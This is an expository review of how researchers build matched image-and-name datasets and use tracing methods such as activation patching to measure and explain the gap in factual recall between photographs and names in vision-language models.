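# Matched entity images and names as a test of factual recall in vision-language models

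## The question that matched images and names are meant to answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. VLMs hold many facts about people, places and works, many of them learned from writing, and a user can ask for one either by naming the thing or by showing a picture of it. Matched datasets let researchers compare the two ways of asking. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such dataset, PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. Each question in PopVQA is about an entity, meaning a person, place, work, brand or kind of object, and has two versions. For the actor Robin Williams, the textual reference is "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", and the visual reference is a photograph of him with "Who is the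 spouse of the subject of this image?". The two versions form a matched pair, and Marsha Garces is a correct answer to both.

A model may get both versions right, in which case the photograph has served as well as the name. It may get both wrong. That usually means the model never learned the fact, and the pair then carries no information about images. The result that interests researchers is a correct answer from the name and a wrong one from the photograph, because the fact is then demonstrably in the model and the photograph has failed to bring it out. The failure is more puzzling still when the model, given the same photograph and asked who is in it, replies "Robin Williams". It can do each half of the task and not the whole. (The reverse also happens. Cohen and colleagues found some entities for which the picture helped, as when a French national team shirt gave away the language an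 athlete speaks.)

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, write that a consistently grounded system should recall the same facts about Stonehenge whether it receives the word or a picture. They tie this to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols become connected to the sensory properties of things. They also point out that a model may answer a visual question wrongly because it misidentified the entity, lacks the fact, or reasoned badly. A failure points to the link between the image and the stored knowledge only once researchers have excluded these causes.

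Over a whole dataset, such failures add up to a difference in accuracy. The recall gap is accuracy with the textual reference minus accuracy with the visual reference, on the same questions, and the relative gap divides this by the textual accuracy:

recall gap = A(text) − A(image)

relative gap = (A(text) − A(image)) / A(text)

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) reports 41 percent and 23 percent for LLaVA-MORE-8B. The recall gap is 18 percentage points, and the relative gap is 18/41, or 43.9 percent. For a model starting from 75 percent, the same 18 points would be a relative gap of 24 percent. Cohen and colleagues report the gap in percentage points, while Venhoff and colleagues report the relative gap, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

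### How a photograph enters the model

The route from photograph to answer is easiest to follow in LLaVA, an open family of VLMs used in much of the research on VLMs' internal mechanisms. LLaVA has three parts. A vision encoder, already trained to extract visual features, turns the photograph into a series of vectors that represent patches of the image. A projection layer maps each vector into the space that the language model uses for words, which produces the image tokens. The language model, called the backbone, then processes the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence.

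*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaVA produces 576 image tokens for a picture. A name in a question usually takes fewer than five. The name's tokens also appeared many times in the backbone's training text, whereas no single image token stands for "Robin Williams".

The backbone is a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with seven billion parameters. At each position in the sequence there is a vector, the hidden state, and each layer updates it by adding two terms:

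new state = old state + attention update + MLP update

The attention sublayer computes its update from the hidden states at other positions, so information moves from the image to the words in this sublayer. The MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. In these models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the next word from the last position after the final layer. Any information from the photograph that affects the answer must therefore reach that position through attention by the end of the final layer.

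Not every VLM works like LLaVA. Venhoff and colleagues distinguish three types:

- **Adapter models** join a pretrained language model to a vision encoder through a light connecting module. LLaVA is the standard example.
- **Native models**, such as GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, learn from images and text together from the start of training.
- **Cross-attention models**, such as Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, leave the image out of the token sequence. Extra blocks inside the backbone read the vision encoder's output directly.

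These labels mix up a model's wiring with its training history, so Gemma-3-12B can accurately be called either native or an adapter model. Venhoff and colleagues class it as native because of how Google trained it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, class it as an adapter model because it too has an image encoder whose output passes into a language decoder, and they note separately that the decoder saw images throughout its pretraining.

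An adapter model is usually built from a text-only language model. Venhoff and colleagues measure textual accuracy on that earlier model rather than on the VLM, so their recall gap also includes any change that training on images made to the backbone's knowledge. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same VLM both versions of a question.

### How text-only models recall a fact

The studies of VLMs start from a finding about text-only models. Researchers locate the source of an answer inside a model by activation patching, in which they copy an internal state from one run into another and observe the effect on the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They first ran the sentence normally and stored every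 hidden state. They then ran it with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model could not use the name. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the clean hidden state at one position and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried something the answer depends on.

For a similar Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy run. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.601, that state's indirect effect would be 0.6, the difference from the noisy run.

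The effect is smaller for most facts. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, the MLP sublayers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLP sublayers receive a representation of the subject and add remembered properties to it, which attention later copies to the last token of the prompt.

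Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the sequence in more detail, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", with "Apple" as the answer. They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLP sublayers enrich the last token of the subject with many associated attributes. At the end of "Iron Man", for instance, the hidden state of GPT-2 comes to encode words like "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".
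2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token draws the one relevant attribute out of the enriched subject.

The evidence for enrichment comes from disabling parts of the model. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the early MLP updates at the subject's last token in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among the 50 words most strongly encoded in that token's state fell by about 88 percent. Cancelling attention updates there reduced the share by less than 30 percent. To test the final step, they blocked the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the answer dropped by up to 60 percent. The roles of MLP and attention sublayers overlap, since MLP sublayers also promoted the final answer at the last token in 31.3 percent of queries, compared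 with 68.2 percent for attention.

If this account holds for a VLM's backbone, a name has an advantage over a photograph. The name's tokens pass through the early MLP layers in a form those layers can use, but the photograph's tokens do so only if they already represent the entity when they reach those layers.

Later papers sometimes treat this picture as more settled than it is. The literature uses "early" loosely. Meng and colleagues call layer 15 of 48 a middle layer, and Basu and colleagues call layers 4 to 7 of 32 middle layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a broadly similar structure in GPT-J, but also a strong attention effect at the subject's last token in the very first layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but found that factual associations in Qwen models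 are concentrated more in attention. This complicates the VLM studies because several of the models they test have Qwen backbones. Also, if patching in a state restores an answer, that state plays a causal part in producing the answer, but the fact need not be stored there. Geva and colleagues cite evidence that editing weights elsewhere can change a fact.

### The two-hop account

A question about a photograph is much like a text question that describes its subject without naming it, such as Venhoff and colleagues' example, "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?". The model has to identify the person from the description before it can recall anything about that person's mother. According to the two-hop account, a model answering from an image must likewise first recognise the entity and then recall the fact.

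The account comes from work on text-only models. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon to reach Yoko Ono. They tested six models and removed prompts that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example by giving "Yoko Ono" in reply to "The spouse of Imagine is". To find the layer at which each entity appeared, they copied hidden states into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what they encode. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the intermediate entity (Lennon, in the example) first appeared at around layer 8 on average, and the final answer at around layer 17.

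This ordering suggests how a model can fail to combine two facts that it can recall separately. If the first hop finishes late, the second has to run in the upper layers, but the knowledge it needs may be stored in lower ones. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching, in which they inserted a hidden state from a later layer at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. The lower layers then run again with the first hop already done. Among prompts where the model recalled each fact separately but failed on the combination, back-patching produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model and the position patched.

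Those percentages rest on a lenient criterion, since a case counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. The successful pair can't be identified without knowing the answer, which is why Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical method. The timing evidence is also weaker than the paper's title implies. In four of the six models, the intermediate entity appeared later, on average, when the model failed, though the delay in LLaMA 2 7B was only 0.2 of a layer. In the other two, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier. Back-patching shows that many of these failures are recoverable from what the model already contains, but it is less clear that the entity's late appearance explains all of them.

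Cohen and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues both extend the account to images, but their explanations differ in a way that is easy to miss. Cohen and colleagues mainly attribute the difficulty to depth, because the model uses so many layers to identify the person in the photograph that too few remain to recall the fact. Venhoff and colleagues emphasize which layers are missed. In their example, a model is shown a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in. The backbone identifies the glacier only in its middle layers, after the early MLP layers that would have supplied "Argentina". Extra layers at the top of the stack should help if the problem is depth, but if the problem is the missed early layers, they would help only if they could do the same work as those layers.

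A gap in recall between images and names is harder to interpret because text-only models also have trouble with indirect references such as "the performer of Imagine". A model given a photograph of Robin Williams must first identify him, a step it can skip when given his name. Part of any gap may therefore reflect the ordinary difficulty of chaining two steps and have little to do with vision.

### What "the same pathway" could mean

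Researchers who study the internals of VLMs want to know whether a model retrieves a fact through the same pathway from a photograph as from a name. "Same pathway" has at least three meanings in this literature, and one can be true of a model when another is not.

Using the same recall mechanism for an image and a name can mean using the same layers. Venhoff and colleagues work at this level when they compare which attention and MLP sublayers matter for recall in a VLM and in its text-only backbone. This test is coarse because one MLP sublayer contains thousands of neurons, and two inputs could depend on different neurons in the same sublayer.

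A stricter meaning is that the model uses the same components for images and text. Nikankin and colleagues look for circuits, which are small sets of components that suffice to reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. They treat individual attention heads and MLP neurons as components and count how many the image and text circuits share.

The phrase can also mean the same function, whichever components carry it out. Nikankin and colleagues test this by replacing the part of the text circuit that handles the words of the question with the corresponding part of the image circuit, then checking whether performance is maintained. If it is, the two parts do equivalent work even where they share few heads or neurons.

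Findings on Gemma-3-12B show why the meanings need to be kept apart. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the model uses a similar pathway for images and names, because the same groups of layers matter for both. Nikankin and colleagues include the same model in a study of five tasks, one of which is factual recall, and describe the circuits for images and text as largely disjoint. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns layers and the second concerns the heads and neurons within them.

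## How the matched datasets are built

A matched pair requires a picture of an identified entity and a question about that entity with a known answer. Before PopVQA, two of the existing visual question sets about outside knowledge came close to meeting these requirements.

### Why researchers did not reuse earlier sets

*ViQuAE, a Dataset for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering about Named Entities* (Lerner, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) builds its questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, by replacing the name in each question with a picture and a vague phrase. One result is "In which year did this ocean liner make her maiden voyage?", shown with a photograph of the Queen Elizabeth 2. Software found the name in each original question and linked it to an entry in Wikidata, a free database of facts about people, places and things. It then picked a photograph from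 Wikimedia Commons and composed a phrase such as "this writer" from the person's listed occupation. The seven co-authors spent about 48 hours reviewing 5,700 of the generated questions. They discarded 2,000 and edited 55 percent of the rest, which left 3,700 questions on 2,400 entities.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) built a much larger dataset, InfoSeek, in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* They took images from nine existing collections that link each picture to a Wikipedia article, and joined these links to facts in Wikidata. This gave 1.35 million combinations of image, question and answer, covering 11,481 entities. Questions that annotators wrote by hand added another 8,900 combinations.

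Cohen and colleagues used neither ViQuAE nor InfoSeek because, they say, the datasets give the answer to each question but not the identity of the entity in the picture, so a researcher can't check whether the model recognised the entity before judging its answer.

Cohen and colleagues' complaint fits InfoSeek's test items, but not ViQuAE or InfoSeek as a whole. Every ViQuAE question began with a name that the software had linked to Wikidata, and Lerner and colleagues report that 18.1 percent of entities overlap between the test and training sets, a figure they could compute only with entity labels for both. One of InfoSeek's two evaluation protocols provides entity labels for the training and validation items and leaves them out only at test time, when the model receives just the image and the question. Under this protocol, a system first recognises the entity and then answers a question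 about it, and Chen and colleagues point out that the split makes it easier to find where an error came from. This is very near to the separation that Cohen and colleagues wanted.

A better reason for building a new dataset is that ViQuAE's questions often contain clues to the answer, as in "Which constituency did this man represent when he was Prime Minister?" Lerner and colleagues welcome such clues because they narrow the search from millions of people to a few hundred. In a matched comparison, however, they may let a model work out the answer without using the picture. Chen and colleagues gave the ViQuAE test questions without the images to PaLM, a text-only language model with 540 billion parameters, and it answered 31.5 percent correctly. Lerner and colleagues' own retrieval system, which is far smaller but did receive the images, scored 22.1 percent. On InfoSeek's hand-written questions,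 PaLM scored only 5.6 percent.

ViQuAE also lacks reliable text-only versions of its questions. The original trivia question names the entity, but where an annotator has edited the image version (by five words on average), the two may no longer be the same question.

InfoSeek is less suitable for this purpose because its questions are so hard. Chen and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, such as what year the Dominus Flevit Church was completed. Even after training on InfoSeek, the best model they tested without access to Wikipedia answered only 22.1 percent of the Wikidata-based questions correctly. For most VLMs of that period, InfoSeek would probably have yielded few pairs where the model could both recognise the entity and recall the fact.

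### Choosing entities and images

To avoid obscure entities, Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA from 15,395 Wikidata entities, each with one image, using page views to pick popular ones. Celebrities make up 63.6 percent of the set, landmarks 18 percent, paintings 14.6 percent and brand logos 3.8 percent. To avoid cropping or distorting the images, they added black borders to make each one square before resizing it to 336 by 336 pixels.

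The mix of entities that counts towards a result can differ greatly from those percentages, because Cohen and colleagues score each model only on entities it can name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 925 of them: 343 logos, 294 celebrities, 168 landmarks and 120 paintings. Logos are under 4 percent of PopVQA but 37 percent of what this model was scored on. It recognised roughly 59 percent of the logos and 3 percent of the celebrities. The large share of logos matters because, as Cohen and colleagues mention in passing, a logo often has the brand's name written on it. For those items the visual reference contains the textual one, so the model may be reading the name rather than recognising the logo.

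Ashok and colleagues took their entities from image classification datasets, in which every picture already has a label. CIFAR100 covers everyday things such as beetles and trains, Food101 covers dishes such as baklava and ceviche, and a third set covers landmarks. Most of these entities are kinds of thing, whereas PopVQA's are individuals, so the facts differ too. For example, one question is about the Hindu festival associated with snakes, and its picture can show any snake. Ashok and colleagues preferred these datasets because each image shows a single object. Their counterexample is a photograph of an apple and an orange on a table. "What colour is an apple?" has one expected answer, but "What color is the object in the image?" has two, so the pair no longer matches.

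The datasets also include a task based on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The textual version is a sum such as "5 + 17 =", and the visual version is "the digit in the image + 17 =". Like the entity tasks, this one requires the model to identify what the image shows and then use it, but the second step is arithmetic rather than recall of a stored fact. An average that includes MNIST therefore mixes factual recall with arithmetic.

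To cover the widest range of entities, Venhoff and colleagues sampled images from WIT, a collection of Wikipedia pictures and text, and used each page's title as the entity's name. A page's picture does not always show its subject, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 list the central entity in each image and then check whether anything on its list matched the title. They kept only the matches, which include ships, hotels, banknotes and small towns. The sample therefore contains only entities that GPT-4.1 could recognise. This presumably favours distinctive subjects, and it may also favour GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which is among the 14 models in the study.

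Nikankin and colleagues needed far fewer entities and chose their pictures more carefully. They collected ten candidate images of each person or landmark from Wikimedia Commons and ranked them with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a piece of text. They kept the highest-ranked image and cropped it to 256 by 256 pixels. They then checked the results by hand and removed pictures that revealed the answer, such as a photograph of a basketball player holding a basketball when the question was which sport the athlete plays.

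Cohen and colleagues addressed the same problem by keeping the pictures and instead removing questions that a viewer could answer without knowing the entity, such as those about a person's eye colour. This takes less work across 15,000 images, but it filters by type of question, so it misses clues that appear only in particular photographs, such as a national team shirt.

### Writing the questions and answers

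Wikidata stores each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. Cohen and colleagues wrote a question template for each relation by hand and filled it in from the triplets, which gave at least two questions per entity and more than 30,000 in all. The large automatic part of InfoSeek was built the same way, with 300 relations. Chen and colleagues inspected 500 examples and found that at most 1.2 percent were wrong. However, templates limit the questions to relations that Wikidata records, and answers go stale when facts change, for example when someone marries or has a child. PopVQA accepts several correct answers to some questions, and comes with code that rebuilds the set from a newer copy of Wikidata. A comparison of two models on PopVQA should therefore use the same edition for both.

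The other large sets use a language model to write the questions. Ashok and colleagues describe their pipeline in most detail:

1. The pipeline fetches the entity's Wikipedia article, cuts it into pieces of at most two sentences, and drops the pieces that do not name the entity.
2. Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model from Meta, writes questions and answers from each piece. It also writes some from the entity's name alone.
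3. The pipeline drops a pair if the answer is longer than seven words or contains the entity's name, or if the question leaves the name out.
4. Llama-3.1-8B judges whether each question has only one answer, and then tries to answer it. The pipeline drops any question that fails either check.
5. After removing duplicates, the pipeline attaches five randomly chosen images of the entity to each question.

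The fourth step keeps only questions that a text-only model of modest size can answer from the name. This makes it more likely that the VLMs under test have learned the facts too. But it also biases the set towards facts that models learn from text, and would tend to exclude facts that a VLM had learned mainly from pictures.

Some of the published questions depend little on the image. One CIFAR100 question is "Which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska?", with "road" as the entity and "Dalton Highway" as the answer. In the image version, the photograph shows only that the entity is a road, and the wording contains almost everything the model needs to answer. Another question is whether ice cream can be made with a blender, and the answer is yes. Ashok and colleagues later remove questions that a model can answer from a blank picture, a check that needs to catch cases like these.

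The paper reports "substantial" agreement among the people who rated the questions, with a kappa above 0.65. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance level to 1 for perfect agreement. The raters were three of the paper's authors, and they rated only 99 questions, 33 from each source except MNIST. Agreement on whether a question was relevant to its entity was 0.74 for Food101 and 0.65 for landmarks, but only 0.13 for CIFAR100. The combined figures nearly match those for landmarks, with 94.9 percent of questions rated relevant, although the average of the three sources is about 90 percent. The headline kappa looks like the value for landmarks alone.

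The raters judged 87 percent of the CIFAR100 questions relevant and 93 percent of the answers correct. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was low, but kappa falls when nearly all the ratings are the same, so a low value doesn't mean the questions are bad. Roughly one question in ten probably has something wrong with it.

The paper reports an average of 792 image-question pairs for each combination of model and source in the main text, but 955 in the appendix. The lower number matches the paper's detailed counts if the three combinations with fewer than 100 pairs are excluded. Each question comes with five images, so 792 pairs could cover as few as 159 different questions. For example, five photographs of Machu Picchu test whether the model recognises it from different angles, but they all test the same fact.

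Venhoff and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the entity's name and text from its Wikipedia page, and had it write a question that does not mention the name. GPT-4.1 also listed other common names for the entity, so that they could later check whether a VLM had identified it using a simple text comparison. They say they chose GPT-4.1 for its strong factual accuracy on another benchmark. The pipeline produced 15,000 questions. The paper lists the contents of a finished item as the image, the verified name with its variants, and the question. It does not list a reference answer, so it is unclear what the models' answers were marked against.

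Nikankin and colleagues ask only which sport an athlete plays, which country a landmark is in, and which instrument a person plays. They took these three questions from an earlier study of text-only models. All three end with "Answer in a single word."

### Two wordings of one question

In PopVQA and in Ashok and colleagues' testbed, the question contains the name, so the visual version needs different wording. Nikankin and colleagues keep the question fixed and put the name in a sentence before it. For example, the textual version is "Consider Dennis Rodman. What sport does this athlete play?", and the visual version is a photograph of Rodman followed by the same question. Venhoff and colleagues do much the same with "Consider the following entity". In this form, the two prompts differ only in whether the entity is given by name or by picture, so a difference in the answers cannot come from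 the wording of the question.

The visual version of a question has to make clear which thing in the picture it is about. Lerner and colleagues give the example of a portrait of the French king Louis Philippe I by Franz Xaver Winterhalter, which could illustrate a question about the king, the painter or the painting. Wording such as "this athlete" or "this landmark" makes the subject clear but also tells the model what type of entity to look for. The phrase "the entity" doesn't specify which thing is meant. In Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark, a photograph of the Grand Palace Hotel had a European Union flag in it, and the VLM Pixtral-12B named the European Union as the entity.

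In PopVQA, the textual score comes from the VLM itself, while Venhoff and colleagues take it from the VLM's original backbone. They list no separate backbone for native models such as GPT-4o, so the score for those presumably comes from the model itself. Ashok and colleagues also question the VLM, but they pair the question that names the entity with an uninformative image, such as a black square or random pixels, so that the model processes an image in both conditions.

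| | Cohen and colleagues (PopVQA) | Ashok and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues (factual recall task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 15,395 entities, at least two questions each | 792 image-question pairs on average per model and source, after filtering | 15,000 questions, of which each model answers 1,000 | 1,265 image prompts and 416 to 454 text prompts, depending on the model |
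| **Entity types** | Celebrities, landmarks, paintings, brand logos | Everyday objects, foods, landmarks, handwritten digits | Subjects of Wikipedia pages | Athletes, musicians, landmarks |
| **Question source** | Wikidata facts in hand-written templates | Llama-3.1-8B; random sums for the digits | GPT-4.1, with text from Wikipedia | Three templates from an earlier study |
| **Answer format** | Wikidata values, with several accepted for some questions | Up to seven words; multiple choice for work on hidden states | One to five words | One word |
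| **Text baseline** | Same VLM, named question | Same VLM, named question with an uninformative image | Original text-only backbone | Same VLM, name in a sentence before the question |
| **Public availability** | Paper links to dataset and code | Paper links to an anonymous repository | Paper names a repository | Paper links to code and data |

### What tracing requires of a question

To score a model, researchers need only its final answer. Activation patching works only if the prompts line up as well.

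Nikankin and colleagues' design shows why. They pair each prompt with a second prompt that has a different answer, for example Dennis Rodman (basketball) with a tennis player. The idea is to patch one component's activity from the tennis player's run into Rodman's and look at the effect on the logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities:

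logit difference = logit of the correct answer − logit of the other entity's answer

If the lead of "basketball" over "tennis" shrinks, that component carried information that separates the two athletes. (There are too many components to test one at a time, so in practice Nikankin and colleagues estimate the effects for all of them together.)

The calculation assumes that a single token determines the model's answer. Real answers are often longer, and a right and a wrong answer may start with the same token. Nikankin and colleagues ask for one word, and if that word takes several tokens, they score only the first, after checking that it differs between the two answers. Ashok and colleagues had the same problem when studying how an answer builds up from layer to layer. They had Llama-3.1-8B turn each question into a multiple-choice one with four options, so that the first token is a letter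 that shows whether the model is right. However, the model can now score 25 percent by guessing, and it can pick the correct answer from the prompt instead of having to produce it.

Token positions must also correspond across prompts, because an average over several hundred prompts means little if the fourth token is part of a name in one prompt and part of the question in another. Nikankin and colleagues therefore use only entities for which "Consider" plus the name is exactly five tokens long, the length that kept the most entities. Models split words into tokens differently, so the number of text prompts ranges from 416 for Qwen2-VL-7B to 454 for Pixtral-12B.

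Two pictures are easy to align because all PopVQA images have the same dimensions and so produce the same number of image tokens in LLaVA. Cohen and colleagues can therefore copy the whole block of image-token states from one photograph's run into another's. Image and name tokens don't match up one to one, because a picture has hundreds of tokens and a name has only a handful. Venhoff and colleagues had to devise a search for the position in the image prompt where states from the name should go. Nikankin and colleagues ignore position when they compare the components that process the picture with those that process the name.

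The two entities in a swap must also suit the same question. A question about which sport someone plays doesn't apply to the Eiffel Tower, so Nikankin and colleagues draw the second prompt from the same template as the first. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues swap a person for a logo, so they replace words like "painting" or "place" in the prompt with "subject", which fits any entity.

Some methods need several images of each entity. One is probing, which trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the entity from a model's hidden states. The probe must be trained on some images of an entity and tested on others, which is impossible with PopVQA because it has only one image per entity. For their probes, Venhoff and colleagues used 2,500 images from 50 classes of ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, instead of their Wikipedia benchmark, with new questions from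 GPT-4.1. Their evidence on when an entity becomes readable inside the model therefore comes from object classes, while their recall gap was measured on individual Wikipedia subjects.

### Natural questions against patchable prompts

Each of these conditions removes questions that people would actually ask. The answers "Marsha Garces", "Dalton Highway" and "on a conveyor belt" (how kaiten restaurants serve sushi) are too long for a one-word format. The question about the Prime Minister's constituency fits no template that would also suit a few hundred other people. The pictures also become less typical, since most photographs of basketball players include a ball. Nikankin and colleagues' set is left with three relations with a small range of likely answers, and a model may not recall the name of someone's spouse in the same way as the country of a landmark.

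The five-token rule can weaken the matching. It applies to names, so it reduces the number of text prompts but leaves all 1,265 image prompts in place. With one image per entity, at least 64 percent of the image prompts cannot have a matching text prompt. This matters less for finding circuits, which relies on averages over many prompts, than for measuring a recall gap, where both accuracies should come from the same questions. Any difference between Nikankin and colleagues' textual and visual scores may partly reflect which entities have names of the right length.

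Cohen and colleagues avoid most of these restrictions by not using PopVQA's factual questions in their patching experiments. Instead, they show the model a photograph, ask it to identify the subject, and record which entity it names after the swap. This method doesn't need one-word answers or fixed templates, and it works with any two entities the model recognises. But the experiments directly test only recognition, so Cohen and colleagues' argument about depth is needed to connect the results to factual recall.

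## Tests that make the comparison fair

A wrong answer to a question about a photograph is evidence about factual recall only if the model recognised the entity and knew the fact. A correct answer can also mislead, because some questions are easy to answer without the photograph. Researchers therefore run three tests on each model for each item before comparing scores. The recognition test checks that the model can name the entity in the image. The knowledge test checks that it can answer the question when the question names the entity. The blank-image test checks that it can't guess the answer when the image carries no information about the entity.

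Ashok and colleagues apply all three tests. Cohen and colleagues apply only the recognition test to PopVQA, and Venhoff and colleagues do the same in their benchmark. For one later experiment, though, they pick 100 questions per model that the backbone answered correctly and the VLM did not, which amounts to a knowledge test on the backbone. Nikankin and colleagues check that each model scores well above chance on the factual recall task as a whole. This shows that the model can do the task, but not that it recognises any particular athlete or landmark.

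### The recognition test

Cohen and colleagues show the model each picture with a prompt such as "Identify by name the subject in this image" and keep the entities it names correctly. Venhoff and colleagues ask for the specific name by which people commonly know the entity, and give "Eiffel Tower" and "Albert Einstein" as sample answers, which make clear that "a tower" or "a scientist" is too general. The entities in Ashok and colleagues' test are mostly kinds of thing, so a general word like "beetle" is the right answer.

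A recognition test excludes questions where the model misidentifies the entity, which can otherwise account for most of the errors in the comparison. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the 1,257 test questions in ViQuAE to four recent VLMs that write out their reasoning before answering. A separate language model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and judged that the VLM had mistaken the entity for another in an average of 76.3 percent of cases. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered an average of 84.9 percent of those questions correctly. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 65 percent of all the wrong answers came from misidentified entities whose facts the models could give by name. Without a recognition test, all of these would count towards the recall gap.

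A model that passes can name the subject when asked only for the name, but it may not identify the same picture when the factual question is put to it in a separate prompt. Cohen and colleagues noticed an error which suggests that recognition does often carry over. When they asked for the subject's spouse, parent, sibling or child, a common wrong answer was the subject's own name. In those cases the model had evidently identified the person but didn't go on to name the relative. Cohen and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so it's unclear how many of the other failures began with the model not recognizing the subject.

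### The knowledge test

A model may recognize Robin Williams's face and name but have no information about whom he married. Ashok and colleagues therefore give the VLM the entity's photograph and a question that names the entity, and keep the item only if the answer is correct. PopVQA has no such test, so a fact that the model lacks usually counts as a failure in both versions. These double failures shrink the gap in percentage points because they increase the number of questions without adding to the difference in correct answers.

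Because the photograph is still present, a question about something visible, such as the colour of an apple, can pass the test without any stored fact. Lucky guesses can pass too. The test also introduces a bias, because it selects only for success with the name. Suppose a model answers each question correctly at random 80 percent of the time, whether it gets a name or a photograph. If researchers keep only the questions it answered correctly by name, its score with names will be 100 percent by construction, while its score with photographs will still be 80 percent. The model will appear to lose 20 percent with photographs even though it has no recall gap.

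The remedy is to ask the named question a second time, under slightly different conditions, and use the second score for comparison. Ashok and colleagues in effect do this when, after filtering, they ask the models the named questions again with an uninformative image in place of the photograph. The models answer 84.70 percent correctly on average. They had answered all of these questions correctly in the knowledge test, with the photograph present, so about 15 percent of their answers became wrong after a change that should not affect a model that knows the fact. The visual score should therefore be compared with 84.70 percent rather than 100 percent.

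### The blank-image test

For this test, Ashok and colleagues pair the visual version of the question with a black square, a white square or random coloured pixels. In a fourth condition, they leave out the image or, for models such as LLaVA whose training altered the backbone, use a null image. They take the most common of the four outputs, breaking ties at random, and drop the item if that output is correct. This should remove questions that can be answered from the wording alone, like the one about the road to the North Slope of Alaska.

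The test makes mistakes in both directions. A model that responds to a black square by saying it is black will pass, even if it would have guessed correctly from a photograph it could not identify. A model that says "France" whenever it has nothing to go on will lose all its questions about which country a French landmark is in, including those it could answer properly. The remaining questions then lean towards less predictable answers.

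PopVQA has no blank-image test, but Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested 6,300 of its questions with a white image in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They dropped any question that at least one of four VLMs answered correctly, along with yes-or-no questions and those that offered a choice with "or". This left 4,863 questions, so at most 23 percent of the sample was guessable by this strict standard. Models usually answer guessable questions correctly in both the image and name versions, which makes the recall gap look smaller than it is.

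### One model, three gaps

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model must answer one question about each of 1,000 entities and can name 400 of them from their pictures.

| Questions counted | Number | Correct from the name | Correct from the image | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50.0%) | 178 (17.8%) | 32.2 points |
| Entity recognised | 400 | 240 (60.0%) | 168 (42.0%) | 18.0 points |
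| Entity recognised and fact known | 240 | 240 (100%) | 160 (66.7%) | 33.3 points |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from the 600 entities that the model can't name. It answers 260 of the questions about them from the name and 10 from the image, so they account for 250 of the 322 answers it loses overall. The recognition test removes these entities, and the gap falls to 18 points.

The knowledge test then removes 160 questions that the model could not answer by name. The model had answered eight of these from the image, perhaps using something visible in it, and those answers had offset some of the losses. The model fails from the image on 80 of the 240 remaining known facts, a loss of 33 percent. The relative gaps for the three rows are 64, 30 and 33 percent.

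A blank-image test would change the result again. If the model could guess 30 of the 240 known facts in that test, and had answered all 30 correctly from the photograph, removing them would leave 130 correct answers out of 210, a loss of 38 percent.

The right figure depends on the question. The first gap, which includes misidentified entities, approximates what someone would experience when pointing a phone at whatever they come across. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails to connect a face it recognises with a fact it knows needs the third gap, corrected for chance as described above. PopVQA's published gaps are of the second kind and Ashok and colleagues' are close to the third, so a larger gap in Ashok and colleagues' results would not by itself mean that their models were worse at using images.

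### Which textual score to use

The recall gap also depends on which model produces the textual score and what else is in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues give the VLM the named question as plain text, so the weights are identical in both versions. But the visual prompt contains hundreds of image tokens and the textual prompt contains none. If the presence of an image alone makes a VLM worse at recalling facts, the gap includes that effect.

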